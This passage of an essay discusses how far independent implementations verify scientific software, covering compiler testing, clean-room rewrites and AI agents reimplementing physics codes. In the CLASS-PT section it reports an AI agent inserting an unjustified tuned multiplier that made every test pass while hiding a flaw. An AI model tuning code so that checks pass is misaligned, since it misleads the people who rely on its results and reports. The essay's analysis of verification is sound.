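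### Compilers that failed separately

C compilers are a much more encouraging case. Regehr's blog post *Independence in N-Version Programming* describes three years of testing them with randomly generated programs. His group compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. They reported about 300 bugs and never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result.

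Regehr's explanation is that most of these bugs were deep inside the optimiser, the part of a compiler that makes programs faster. Each compiler's optimiser represents the program in its own way, so its developers face problems that developers of other compilers don't. In Knight and Leveson's task, more of the difficulty came directly from the specification, which all the programmers shared.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look because Regehr looked for identical wrong outputs, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two programs failed. Regehr's group also didn't test some tricky parts of the C language, such as rounding modes. In earlier work on one such part, every compiler was sometimes wrong, but nobody checked whether they were wrong on the same inputs.

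A reader of the post objected that the method can't reveal a bug that all compilers share. Regehr agreed, and replied that if every compiler does the same thing, the standard should probably change. That is reasonable for a programming language, whose users depend on what compilers actually do, but a physics program's results have to match nature, so they can be wrong even when every implementation agrees.

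### Fresh derivation and translation

The seismic companies and the compiler developers wrote their programs from a description of the task. A coding agent often translates an existing program into another language instead. Comparing the two programs is a good test of whether the translation is faithful, but it provides little evidence that the original is right, because a faithful translation keeps the original's mistakes, as does every variant from the Galápagos tool.

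Software companies use clean-room engineering to avoid copying code. One team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that never sees the original writes the new program. The new program can still inherit mistakes through the specification. For example, someone writing a specification from the insurer's program might record that it leaves out payments from years without an exchange rate.

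It is hard to tell from finished code which procedure its author followed. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had agents rewrite six Python projects with the original in the same workspace. In the larger of their two experiments, they asked for a complete redesign 54 times, and 42 of the results scored below 25% on a tool that measures overlap between programs. The score also depended heavily on chance. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical runs fell on both sides of 25%.

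Moumoula and colleagues then wrote their own version of each project from a description of what it should do. They looked for traces of the original, such as the same outside libraries or unusual constants, in both their versions and the agents' rewrites, but these traces distinguished the two groups no better than chance. The researchers didn't measure shared faults. Still, anyone who needs a fresh derivation should control and record what the agent can read, because inspecting the code afterwards won't show whether it drew on the original.

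### AI rewrites of established codes

In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), Nguyen describes supervising Claude Code as it rewrote CLASS-PT, an established program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could read the original code and its outputs, and its tests compared nine output curves from the two programs.

The comparison was very useful for finding copying mistakes. Nguyen recorded 15 issues over 57 sessions, and the agent resolved 10 of them alone. It typically compared intermediate values from the two programs until it found where they diverged, then corrected a wrong unit, an incomplete table or a badly spaced grid.

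Six of the nine curves were still wrong by between 8% and 86%. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, but no adjustment could have worked, because it had copied the simpler of two methods in the original, which assumes that a smoothing effect is the same in every direction. A general request to reconsider the design didn't help. The agent switched methods only after Nguyen pointed out that the effect depends on direction, and it then needed just one session.

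Two curves were still off by 1–2%. The agent tried values between 0 and 1 for a new multiplier and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the original, and every test passed. But 0.27 didn't correspond to anything in the theory or in CLASS-PT, and Nguyen expects the program would have been wrong for any universe with different properties from the one used for tuning.

Nguyen had banned such fudge factors from the start, and the project's tests already covered several sets of cosmological parameters, but neither measure prevented this one. Nguyen asked what the number represented, and setting it to zero pushed other errors above 1%, which showed that it was compensating for a flaw elsewhere. The proper correction took three lines of code and used no tuned number. Editing the insurer's second program until its total matches creates the same problem.

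*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar project with CLASS, a program that predicts the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote CLASS over a few days, testing its version against the original. The target was agreement within 0.1%, which is how closely CLASS typically matches CAMB, the other standard program. Claude's version came within 1% on its main outputs but was not accurate enough everywhere for serious use. For a while Claude tested it with only one set of parameters, so it could have missed errors that appear only with other parameters.

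Errors inherited from CLASS are a fairly small concern here. Any CLASS error that CAMB doesn't share is probably no larger than the usual 0.1% difference between the two programs. The remaining gap of up to 1% between Claude's version and CLASS is a bigger concern.

### Programs written from publications

Reimplementing a model from a paper instead of its code avoids copying the programmer's mistakes, but the paper may be unclear. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), a Claude agent read a published study and wrote its own implementation of the study's model of how a material releases tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The agent first left out a term for the disappearance of defects in the material, reflecting an ambiguity in the study. A second agent working from the same study could easily have left it out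 too.

The finished program reproduced the measured release of tritium. Measurements are a valuable check because they don't come from another program, but this check is limited because the developers adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data. Such adjustments can hide a missing term, much as the multiplier of 0.27 hid the wrong method. The paper concludes that a human reviewer must look for versions that are physically plausible but wrong.

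Published results can also expose mistakes in a reimplementation. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), Claude Code wrote programs from papers' descriptions and found errors in its own formulas by comparing its results with the papers' tables. However, the researchers did not audit the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code, so the same agent wrote the programs, ran them and reported how well their results matched the published ones.

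### New results with no original to copy

When an AI system produces a new result, it can't tune its program to a published answer. In September 2026, von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* described how Claude had met a challenge that von Hippel, a former physicist, had set a month earlier. The task was to calculate a scattering amplitude, a formula physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. They approximate this formula with successive corrections called loops, each much harder to calculate than the last. The record for this amplitude, in a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods, was eight loops.

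Zhang (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Claude calculated a nine-loop scattering amplitude over several days with almost no supervision. Claude started from a large set of candidate functions and used physical laws to rule out those that didn't fit. It did the whole calculation by two separate routes, each costing roughly $1,000 to $2,000. The two routes agreed on all of the answer's nonzero coefficients, of which there are more than 100,000.

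A match that long nearly rules out unrelated errors, but the same model carried out both routes and could have misapplied the same physical law twice. Separate verification by Lance Dixon, a physicist whose group had set the eight-loop record, therefore adds a good deal of confidence. In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel notes that this kind of problem is easy to verify and that another group got most of the result at about the same time. Von Hippel also discloses having been paid for the earlier post and not having seen Claude's logs.

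Mathematicians can check a new proof in a similar way. Anthropic described a project on the Riemann zeta function in which Claude had separate subagents review its proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the new finding again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work.

An older program that uses a different method can also check a new calculation. Schwartz (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out all the calculations for *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, a paper about a point where the usual approximations for the shape of the debris from particle collisions break down. The plan, which Schwartz describes in a post for Anthropic, included numerical checks against EVENT2, an existing program that simulates collisions by random sampling.

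EVENT2 shares no formulas or code with Claude's calculation, and it was written before Claude's result existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to match. Claude's formulas could still have been adjusted to match EVENT2, so the check is most convincing where the formulas were final before anyone ran the comparison. Random noise in the simulation can also hide small errors.
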